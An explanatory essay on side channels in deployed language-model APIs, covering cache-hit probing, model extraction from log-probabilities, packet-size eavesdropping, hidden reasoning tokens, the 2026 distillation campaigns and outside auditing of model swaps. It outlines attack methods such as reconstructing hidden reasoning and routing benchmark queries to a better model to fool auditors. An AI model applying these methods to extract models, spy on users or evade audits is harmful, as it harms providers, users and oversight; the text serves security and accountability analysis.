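# Side channels in deployed language models as security vulnerabilities and as tools for outside oversight

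## What a model behind an interface reveals to outsiders

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep those models on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The company that runs a model, its provider, keeps private the model's size and parameters (the numbers that training sets), the notes the model writes for itself before it answers, other customers' conversations, and changes to the model after release.

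A language model behind an interface reveals some information that its provider does not publish. Outsiders can observe how long an answer takes to arrive, the size of the messages that carry it, the number of units billed, and sometimes the probabilities behind each word. Researchers have used such signals to measure part of a commercial model, guess the subject of encrypted chats, and detect that a model had changed from one month to the next. Security researchers call these signals side channels and usually advise closing them. That advice is harder to apply here because some of the people reading the signals are checking up on the provider.

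### The prompt goes in

When a customer's program sends text to one of OpenAI's models, software first splits the text into tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In an example from OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, a program sends "Hello!" and the model replies "Hello! How can I assist you today?" The reply is nine tokens long, with seven words and two punctuation marks. A rarer word may take several tokens. OpenAI also bills by the token.

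The model must then process the whole prompt before it can produce anything, and providers reduce this work through prompt caching. If a recent request began with exactly the same text, the provider reuses the calculations it stored for that text. A law firm's software might put the same 3,000 tokens of instructions before every question, so after the first request only the question is new. On OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6, the shared beginning must be at least 1,024 tokens long. The reused part then costs a tenth of the normal price or less, and the answer usually starts sooner.

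With prompt caching, a fast start to an answer reveals that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. In its guide to the feature, OpenAI warns developers about "cache-hit probing", in which one user of an application submits guesses at another user's prompt and watches for hits. Giving each user a separate cache key helps prevent this. An attacker can also detect hits without timing the responses, because the usage data returned with each answer include the number of cached tokens.

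### Scores become words

To choose the next token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 of them, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token with score $z_i$ the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

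where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Their natural logarithms, the log-probabilities, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them are the same as the gaps between the logits. Anyone who receives log-probabilities thus has the model's raw scores for those tokens, short of one unknown constant.

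In OpenAI's example, the first token of the reply is "Hello", with a log-probability of −0.317 (73%), and the runner-up is "Hi", with −1.319 (27%). The model normally picks at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt might well produce "Hi" next time. A customer who sees only the text gets one sample per request, and would have to repeat the request many times to estimate the probabilities that a single response with log-probabilities provides.

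OpenAI returns log-probabilities only when customers request them, and only for up to the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Some models don't return them at all. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, as not supporting log-probabilities, without explanation. The example on the reference page uses a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning turned off.

The model computes the full set of scores from a much shorter internal list of numbers. The length of that list, called the hidden dimension, is a rough guide to the model's size. Carlini and colleagues recovered it for several OpenAI models through the API.

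### The part nobody outside reads

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Anthropic's documentation shows its model Claude finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace contains the divisions (1071 is twice 462 plus 147, 462 is three times 147 plus 21, and 147 is seven times 21), and the answer, 21, follows.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. Customers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on newer models. OpenAI also withholds the raw text. Both companies still charge for every token of it, and OpenAI includes the number of reasoning tokens in the usage data. A trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, so the count gives customers some idea of how much hidden reasoning the model did.

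### The answer comes back

Most chat products stream their answers: the provider sends tokens as the model produces them, singly or in small batches, and the words appear on the screen bit by bit. Encryption protects the content on the way. It does little for the size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, put the relation in one line:

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

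with $C$ a small constant. In the reply above, " I" takes two bytes and " assist" takes seven, counting the space in front of each. If each travels in its own message and nothing else in the messages differs, the encrypted versions also differ by five bytes. Somebody who cannot decrypt a single letter can still read off the sequence of lengths.

The delays between messages also carry information. Some providers speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single step. When the text is predictable, the large model accepts more of the draft and the words come faster. *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey of privacy risks by Du, Li and colleagues (2025), lists attacks that exploit these delays as one of three types of side-channel attack on chatbots, alongside attacks on cache timing and on packet lengths. Total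 response time grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, and McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work that used it to infer which language a model was translating into.

OpenAI now pads streamed messages with random characters by default to even out their sizes. Its reference page describes the padding as a mitigation for "certain side-channel attacks". Customers who trust their network can turn it off to save bandwidth.

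### The bill

A request to GPT-6.1 Sol might have a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 8,000 of them already in the cache, and produce 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer. OpenAI lists prices per million tokens of $2 for ordinary input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. Excluding any charge for storing new text in the cache, the input costs about half a cent and the output 5.3 cents. The reasoning, which the customer cannot read, accounts for roughly 87% of the total.

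The token count gives the customer some information about hidden work, but it is the provider's own report about its service, and the customer has no simple way to verify it. Anthropic's documentation states that the billed count will not match the tokens in the response.

### Which of these are side channels

The term "side channel" comes from cryptography. A cipher can be mathematically sound while the device running it leaks the key. In the textbook example, a lock checks a code digit by digit and stops at the first mistake, so a slower refusal means more correct digits. *Side-Channel Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes leakage from "a physical cryptosystem" and lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. A newer entry, *side channel*, comes from NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning and covers inferring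 a secret from the "non-functional characteristics" of a program, such as its execution time or memory, or from indirect physical effects such as power use.

Delays and packet sizes fit both definitions comfortably. Nobody designed them to tell anyone anything.

Log-probabilities are a side channel only in a loose sense. They are part of the documented output, and customers have ordinary uses for them, such as seeing how confident a model was in a word, but the provider did not intend the inferences that a skilled reader can draw from them. Carlini and colleagues assume an interface that leaks nothing beyond its official answers, and they explicitly exclude timing side channels. Strictly speaking, then, they stole part of a model without using a side channel. Token counts are also side channels only in the loose sense, since providers publish them for billing.

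A looser use of "side channel" covers any output that reveals more than the provider intended. This definition is more useful for policy, because the kind of signal makes no difference to thieves or auditors. The strict distinction still matters for the remedy. A provider can remove log-probabilities by deleting a field, but it can only obscure how long an answer takes, and obscuring it slows responses or uses more bandwidth.

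### What the signals give away, and to whom

The hidden facts differ in whose secrets they are. Properties of the model, such as its hidden dimension, are trade secrets. Information about other users, such as the topic of a chat or the wording of a cached prompt, belongs to people who usually don't know it is leaking. Other facts concern the provider's own conduct, such as whether it still serves the model it advertised or has quietly swapped in a cheaper version (model substitution), and whether its token counts are right.

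Outsiders already have evidence about providers' conduct. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed the log-probabilities of models at a range of providers over several months. It shows one change in Grok 4 at its developer, xAI, between July and October 2025, and three in a DeepSeek model at Fireworks, a company that hosts other firms' models, between June and December. These examples were picked because they contain changes, so they can't show how common changes are. A change is also not necessarily misconduct. At another host, Chutes, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text.

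Four kinds of observer read the signals. A paying customer has an account and sees whatever the API returns. A network eavesdropper has no account and sees only encrypted traffic; McDonald and Bar Or give the examples of an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café wifi. A competitor wants to copy the model, either by recovering its parameters or by training its own model on the answers (distillation). An independent auditor checks the model or the provider through work that the provider neither chose nor directed.

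These four roles become two at the interface, because the competitor and the auditor both open an account, pay, and send requests like any other customer. They differ in how they use the answers.

| Signal | Paying customer | Network eavesdropper | Competitor | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The answer | Nothing, because of encryption | Material for training a copy | Signs that the model is not the advertised one |
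| Log-probabilities | How sure the model was of each token | Nothing | The hidden dimension | A change in the model since the last check |
| Delays | Whether the cache held the start of the prompt, possibly from another user | Clues to the topic | Clues to how the provider speeds up the model | Whether users share a cache |
| Packet sizes | Nothing beyond the text | Token lengths and clues to the topic | Nothing beyond the text | Whether the provider pads its messages |
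| Token counts | The basis of the bill | A rough estimate from the response time | How much the model reasons on a task | Whether the charges look plausible |

Attack and oversight uses overlap most for log-probabilities, which both competitors and auditors want. Packet sizes are most useful to eavesdroppers, and other observers would lose little without them.

### Three views on what to do

Providers have started to restrict what their interfaces reveal. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI's interface also has a system fingerprint field, which identifies the configuration a model runs on and helps customers notice when it changes. The reference page now marks that field as deprecated, meaning that customers should stop relying on it.

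One view is that all such leaks are ordinary vulnerabilities, which providers should close before thieves and eavesdroppers exploit them further. Another is that outsiders should remain able to measure deployed models, because the same signals are often the only evidence about a provider that does not come from the provider. A third is that providers should close the public leaks and instead give selected evaluators deeper access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

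Which of them is right depends largely on whether closing these signals to attackers also ends independent checking, and the answer may differ from one signal to the next.

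## The case for closing the leaks

Providers want their interfaces to reveal less because rivals copy their models. Side channels are far more useful for recovering a model's parameters than for distillation, which needs only the model's answers. The campaigns that alarmed Washington in 2026 mostly collected answers, so much of the copying that caused the alarm could continue even if providers closed their side channels.

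### From solving equations to collecting answers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models that ran on online services from Amazon and a company called BigML. One kind of target was logistic regression, a simple model that might estimate whether a borrower will default. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

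$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, which the customer chooses, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. A customer who receives the exact probability can undo the conversion:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

Every answer then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 suitable questions reveal all of them. Extraction is harder if the model returns only a yes or no instead of a probability, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that it is still possible.

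A large language model has too many parameters, in too many layers, for anyone to recover them all this way. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, but their method did not recover any earlier layers.

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Companies still use distillation to shrink their own models. Google, for example, distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Distilling a competitor's model to compete with it breaches the terms of service, but the copier needs no special signal beyond the text it pays for.

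### What providers stand to lose

In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). By a rough estimate, the text used for such copying costs far less than a large training run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges in which Chinese developers were copying its model Claude. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, OpenAI's price for output from GPT-6.1 Sol, that text would cost $1.5 million to $4 million, while CNAS puts the cost of large training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. The copier still needs a training run of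 its own, but it can shorten or skip some of the research the original developer paid for. If rivals can do this within months of every release, the developer has only those months to earn its money back.

CNAS adds that distillation spares Chinese developers' own computing power, which US export controls have made scarce.

The argument least tied to the companies' profits is about safety. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a distilled model may keep its source's coding ability while having learned "little, if any" of its safety training. This is plausible because a model learns to refuse a request for help with a bioweapon partly from refusals in its training data. Someone who collects millions of coding sessions gets few refusals for the copy to imitate. Other protections, such as software that screens requests and staff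 who close accounts, are outside the model, so training on its answers can't transfer them. Anthropic argues that foreign labs could build the unprotected abilities into military and surveillance systems, and that open release would put those abilities beyond any single government's control.

Neither Anthropic nor the Forum supports this with tests of a distilled model. A copier can also add its own safety training. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers about dissidents and party leaders, apparently to train its own models, which suggests that it trains in some limits, though not the ones Anthropic would choose. A freely downloadable model with dangerous skills is just as dangerous if its makers developed those skills unaided. The safeguards argument is therefore only as strong as the claim that distillation gives copiers abilities they would otherwise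 lack or would gain later.

Leaks also expose people who have no part in the competition between developers. An eavesdropper who reads packet sizes can learn the topic of a stranger's encrypted chat, and someone who probes a shared cache can confirm what another customer wrote. A patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis has not agreed to this and has no practical way to notice it. Of the reasons to close side channels, this one is the hardest to dispute, and it does not depend on claims about China or lost revenue.

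A partial theft may also lead to a larger one. Carlini and colleagues recovered only a small part of each model, but they warned that extensions of their attack might recover more, and that a model with one known layer is no longer a complete black box. Those who copy models from their text output have also become more ambitious. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, began by collecting Claude's answers through many types of account and later tried to reconstruct its reasoning traces. CNAS points out that the gains can then spread, because other Chinese developers can distil freely from the first model to absorb them. Security engineers ordinarily fix a small leak without waiting for proof that it leads to a big one, since the fix usually has few drawbacks. With language models, the drawbacks also depend on who else was using the leaked signal.

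### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it reported in February that three Chinese developers had reached the model through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Why Anthropic names the company |
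|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, "censorship-safe" rewrites | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product roadmap |

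MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for roughly 1%.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions. It also cites matching internet addresses and, in some cases, other companies that saw the same actors on their own platforms. It published none of the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust both the logs and Anthropic's reading of them. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That is suggestive, but an ordinary heavy customer might also switch to a better model that quickly.

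The reports probably name the right companies. Metadata that leads to named researchers is hard to explain innocently, and OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models, according to Just Security. Toner is sceptical of some of the policy built on these reports, but says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. But knowing who sent the requests doesn't show how much the answers improved the companies' models.

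OpenAI's case involved fewer requests for something more closely guarded. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on September 30, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fit one extraction pattern. That is about four requests per user, compared with an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account in Anthropic's figures. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

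OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all of it was related. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. The company told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That may well be true, since describing how it recognised the operators would help others avoid detection, but without that information readers have only OpenAI's word for the attribution.

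The US government made the broadest accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory issued on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from late 2024 onwards, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

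The advisory lists the American models each company used, but its passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot do not explain how the agencies know. This is normal for intelligence work, but it makes the lists hard to assess. Some entries look wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, both after that period and long after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3 later in 2025, so the agencies may only have the dates wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Under the Frontier Model Forum's own definition, distilling an open model with such a licence is authorised.

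### The replies, and the charge of pretext

The Chinese government had already answered an earlier version of the charge. On July 22 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the administration had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Five days later, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied that US threats of sanctions "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, because many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably to suggest there was no time to copy.

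Neither point is very strong. Many Chinese models are free to download, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation, so an American company that distils R1 doesn't break its terms. As for the interval, if Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax began collecting answers from a new model within a day. Training on those answers takes longer, but a developer can add them to a model that is already well into development.

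China's response to the September advisory was more general. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the reporter. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by September 10, the ministry had not disputed any of the claims about individual companies, and no company was publicly known to have done so. Their silence isn't an admission, but the claims were unusually checkable, down to the names of particular models, and the ministry and the companies were best placed to rebut them.

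The better argument that the distillation accusations are a pretext is that the accusers have an interest in making them. American developers are losing some customers to cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic also uses distillation to defend chip export controls, which it already favoured. Rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence that the controls have failed, but Anthropic answers that the progress depends in significant part on copying. China's Ministry of Commerce said that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported that, as of mid-October, the US had put no Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation.

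Several competing companies have reported distillation, and they can be right even if they have a motive to make the accusation. The claim that distillation explains China's progress is much weaker than the claim that it happens. Toner told the Senate that public information does not show how significant distillation is, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Toner considers other causes, including the developers' own innovation, at least as important. Hackers and insiders can steal a whole model, which distillation cannot do, and too narrow a focus on distillation could draw attention away from them.

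CNAS gives the fullest reply, arguing mainly that these are skilled companies in a cutthroat market and that running such elaborate campaigns for no benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". It also cites Chinese researchers who describe a reliance on shortcuts, and limited experiments in which distillation improved scores on particular benchmarks. It adds that China's industry for expert training data is underdeveloped, which gives developers a reason to look elsewhere. All of this is evidence that the campaigns bring some benefit. It is weaker evidence of how large the benefit is, because a campaign that uses a few million dollars' worth of tokens would be worth running for quite a modest gain.

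The paper also overstates how much was taken relative to R1's training data. CNAS says that even if the tokens taken from Claude were divided among the three companies, each share would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion in one of R1's training sets, the examples of good answers that DeepSeek used to refine the model. A third of the estimated total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The shares were also far from equal. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it took about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 set contained.

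CNAS concedes that nobody can currently measure the gain from distillation directly. An analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, but has neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, which are probably easier to distil but are also the skills that a developer with limited resources would choose to work on. CNAS argues that policymakers should act anyway, since waiting for complete information could mean waiting until the damage is done.

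Some newer evidence points towards real dependence. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an unnamed person familiar with the matter attributes the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. One anonymous source is thin support, but this account concerns a Chinese company's own schedule instead of an American company's logs. That same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. The company may be capable of original work and still go faster with American models' answers to train on.

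### How much closing side channels would help

CNAS divides adversarial distillation into four methods. Copiers use a stronger model to write training examples, supply reasoning, clean up data, and grade the answers of a model in training. Of these outputs, providers try to hide only the reasoning. Ordinary customers want the other three as well, so providers cannot withhold them without closing the business.

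Log-probabilities would help someone copy a model, but the largest copying campaign that any company has described in detail did not use them. It targeted Anthropic, whose interface does not return them. Anthropic's account does not mention response times or packet sizes either. MiniMax could have conducted its 13 million exchanges through an interface that returned only text.

The remedies that companies and agencies favour also focus on who is asking and why, and leave what the interface returns almost unchanged. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise developers to watch for suspicious accounts and usage, to alter answers subtly for suspected copiers, and to share intelligence with one another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that stopping distillation is ultimately a technical question. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that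 the company looks for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning, or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

Hidden reasoning is the exception. OpenAI responded to the July campaign partly by fixing a bug that had exposed such reasoning, and in October Anthropic restricted changes to conversation history for a similar purpose, Zhou reports. This is a small part of the problem by volume, since OpenAI counted 16,000 requests over two days, a thousandth of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges. But volume probably understates its importance, because a trace of how a strong model works through a hard problem may be more useful for training a copy than the finished answer. Concealing the original trace is still only a partial defence. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind completed answers, which produces usable training text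 without revealing the trace.

Providers therefore have good reason to pad their packets and separate their customers' caches, and some reason to limit log-probabilities, which have already revealed part of a model. The campaigns of 2026 add a reason to guard reasoning traces but very little to the case against the other signals, although a company that has just lost millions of answers to a competitor may not make that distinction. Toner saw the risk that secrecy would go too far, and told the senators that intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" for withholding information that could help governments and the public understand the risks of AI.

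## The case for keeping deployed models measurable by outsiders

Carlini and colleagues treated the numbers that revealed part of OpenAI's models as a leak for providers to fix. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, at the University of Southern California, found nearly the same leak at about the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), however, they call it a feature that providers may want to keep because it lets customers hold providers to account.

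Researchers spent under $1,000 to estimate the hidden dimension of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from its log-probabilities. They measured 4,600 to 4,650 but guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measurement.

The outputs also contain a signature, a mathematical pattern from the model's final layer that two different models are very unlikely to share. A customer who recorded it every month could tell several kinds of change apart. If the scores change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably edited the hidden instructions it puts before each prompt, or retrained only part of the model. A new signature suggests that the provider retrained the whole model or replaced it. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated the signature on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies from many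 stages of training. It distinguished one copy from those just before and after it. They did not try to detect changes by a commercial provider.

### A check the provider does not run

One argument for keeping such signals is that only the provider can see what its servers are running. A company that sells access to Llama 405B, a large open model, could save money by serving the 70B version instead, or by storing the model's parameters less precisely (quantisation). In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to tell a quantised model's text from the original's, but it did no better than chance. They found log-probabilities much more sensitive to such changes.

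The provider also supplies the log-probabilities, so if it swaps the advertised model for a cheaper one, it could forge them. But to know what values to forge, it would have to run the advertised model, which costs the money that the swap saves. Forgery saves money only if the provider can tell which requests come from an auditor and run the advertised model just for those.

The case for outside measurement therefore depends on auditors being able to test a model without the provider noticing. A commentator writing as obsecurus, in *The API Is a Two-Way Mirror*, compares the problem to Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. A provider can do the same with a well-known benchmark by sending its questions to a better model and all other requests to a cheaper one. It can't do this if the auditor's requests look like ordinary use, an advantage evaluators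 usually lose when they arrange their tests with the provider.

Public signals also let anyone repeat a check, including people who doubt the result. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from about 98% in March to 2% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out whether the number was prime. The behaviour had changed, but the score made the change look like a collapse in ability. OpenAI had released the two versions under separate names, so the change of model was not secret. Still, the case shows that outsiders can easily misread a change, and that other outsiders can quickly correct them when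 the test is public.

The last step in the argument is that this signal does little harm. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing a model's hidden dimension doesn't let a competitor fully recover its final layer or improve their own model. Closing the leak would also inconvenience some customers, because the most practical fix the researchers found was to remove a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, which those customers use to block unwanted words.

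### What outsiders have noticed

Users often claim that a company has secretly changed its model. In the four cases below, the company confirmed at least part of the claim.

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only when they persisted into late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the bugs the company found. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy controls kept engineers from looking at many of the affected conversations.

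These bugs showed up as bad answers, which users could notice without any special signal. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in the case contradicts that.

The case also shows why behaviour is a slow way to find a rare fault. The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on August 5. If requests are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all miss the fault is

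$$0.992^n$$

so an outsider would need about 373 requests for a 95% chance of meeting it even once. By the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests, and 18 would have been enough. These figures are only rough, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. Someone who met the fault also had to recognise it as more than an ordinary bad answer.

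On September 27, 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that some of their messages were going to a model they had not chosen. They found out from an accidental label in the data accompanying the answers, which named the model as "gpt-5-chat-safety". A day later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that switches models for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, 2025).

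OpenAI had already publicly described the router earlier that month as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", and The Decoder noted that Turley's description was broader. One user, Lex (2025), claimed in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that any affectionate or personal remark could trigger the switch. In one example, a plain request to condense a reply stayed with the chosen model, while a similar request that began by praising the chatbot by its nickname was sent to a different one. Turley's statement was narrower than this claim, and the 48 exchanges in Lex's analysis are too few to establish it.

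Turley added that users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT. They still have to trust the provider for the answer. Cai and colleagues got several open models to misstate who made them just by adding a hidden instruction.

Another label revealed the origin of a coding model in March 2026. Cursor, an American coding software company, launched Composer 2 as "frontier-level coding intelligence" without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer found "kimi" in the model's identifier within hours. Cursor confirmed the connection, also within hours, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base.

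Kimi's licence permits commercial use, and Moonshot said Cursor had access through an authorised partnership, so nobody had stolen anything. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Cursor's statement that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the Kimi base. Outsiders have no simple way to check that figure. The origin of the next version, Composer 2.5, was public. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Cursor built it from Kimi's parameters.

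Finlayson and colleagues suggest using signatures to catch companies that pass off an open model as their own, but they warn that slight retraining can defeat the method. A forgotten label revealed the open model that Cursor had used. Signatures would probably have failed to identify it, because Cursor retrained all of its parameters.

Only one of these cases involves a side channel in the strict sense, and it is the least settled. In early 2026 Anthropic stopped displaying Claude's reasoning by default in Claude Code, its coding tool. Each hidden block of reasoning still came with a signature field (unrelated to the model signatures above). Users couldn't read the field, but they could measure its length. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) examined 7,146 earlier blocks in which the reasoning was visible and found a correlation of 0.97 between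 the length of the field and the length of the reasoning. It used the field's length to estimate that the typical block of reasoning had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, and to roughly 600 in March. Claude wrote the analysis from the user's logs.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He also named two changes that would have affected how long Claude reasoned: the model began setting that length automatically on February 9, and Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium in early March.

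On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that users' complaints about quality were right. It traced them to a lower default effort level, a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and an instruction to write less. Staff use and internal evaluations had not reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic had announced the effort change inside the product, but it did not know about the bug until after it had shipped.

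Anthropic did not confirm benvanik's estimate. The estimated drop began before any of the three changes, though the February change that Cherny mentioned could account for it. Other users had already complained about the behaviour they saw, and they might well have got their answer without anyone measuring the field.

All four cases support the claim that outsiders notice things a company has missed or left out. They give less support to side channels, because outsiders noticed most of the problems through bad answers and careless labels. The case for log-probabilities rests more on quiet changes, such as quantisation, that may never prompt many complaints. The changes in Grok 4 and in a hosted DeepSeek model described earlier are examples of what log-probabilities can detect, but the evidence for them is the measurements themselves.

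### Noise, patches and safety

These signals are noisy. When Cai and colleagues ran the same models on different chips and software, the log-probabilities did not match exactly. Commercial providers add more variation by processing many customers' requests together. An auditor who treated every difference as proof of a swapped model would soon accuse an honest company, and obsecurus concedes that careless suspicion harms honest vendors as much as dishonest ones.

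The usual reply is to measure repeatedly, learn the normal variation and look for a shift that lasts. This detects changes reasonably well, but to show that a provider is serving the model it advertised, the auditor also needs a trusted copy for comparison. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model like Llama, but outsiders have no copy of Claude or GPT. For those models, they may be able to show that something has changed since last month, but not whether last month's model was the one advertised.

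A provider can also remove or restrict a signal at any time, as OpenAI and Google did after the attack by Carlini and colleagues. Cursor quickly closed the opening that had exposed its label, and according to VentureBeat, the previous version of Cursor's model had no such opening.

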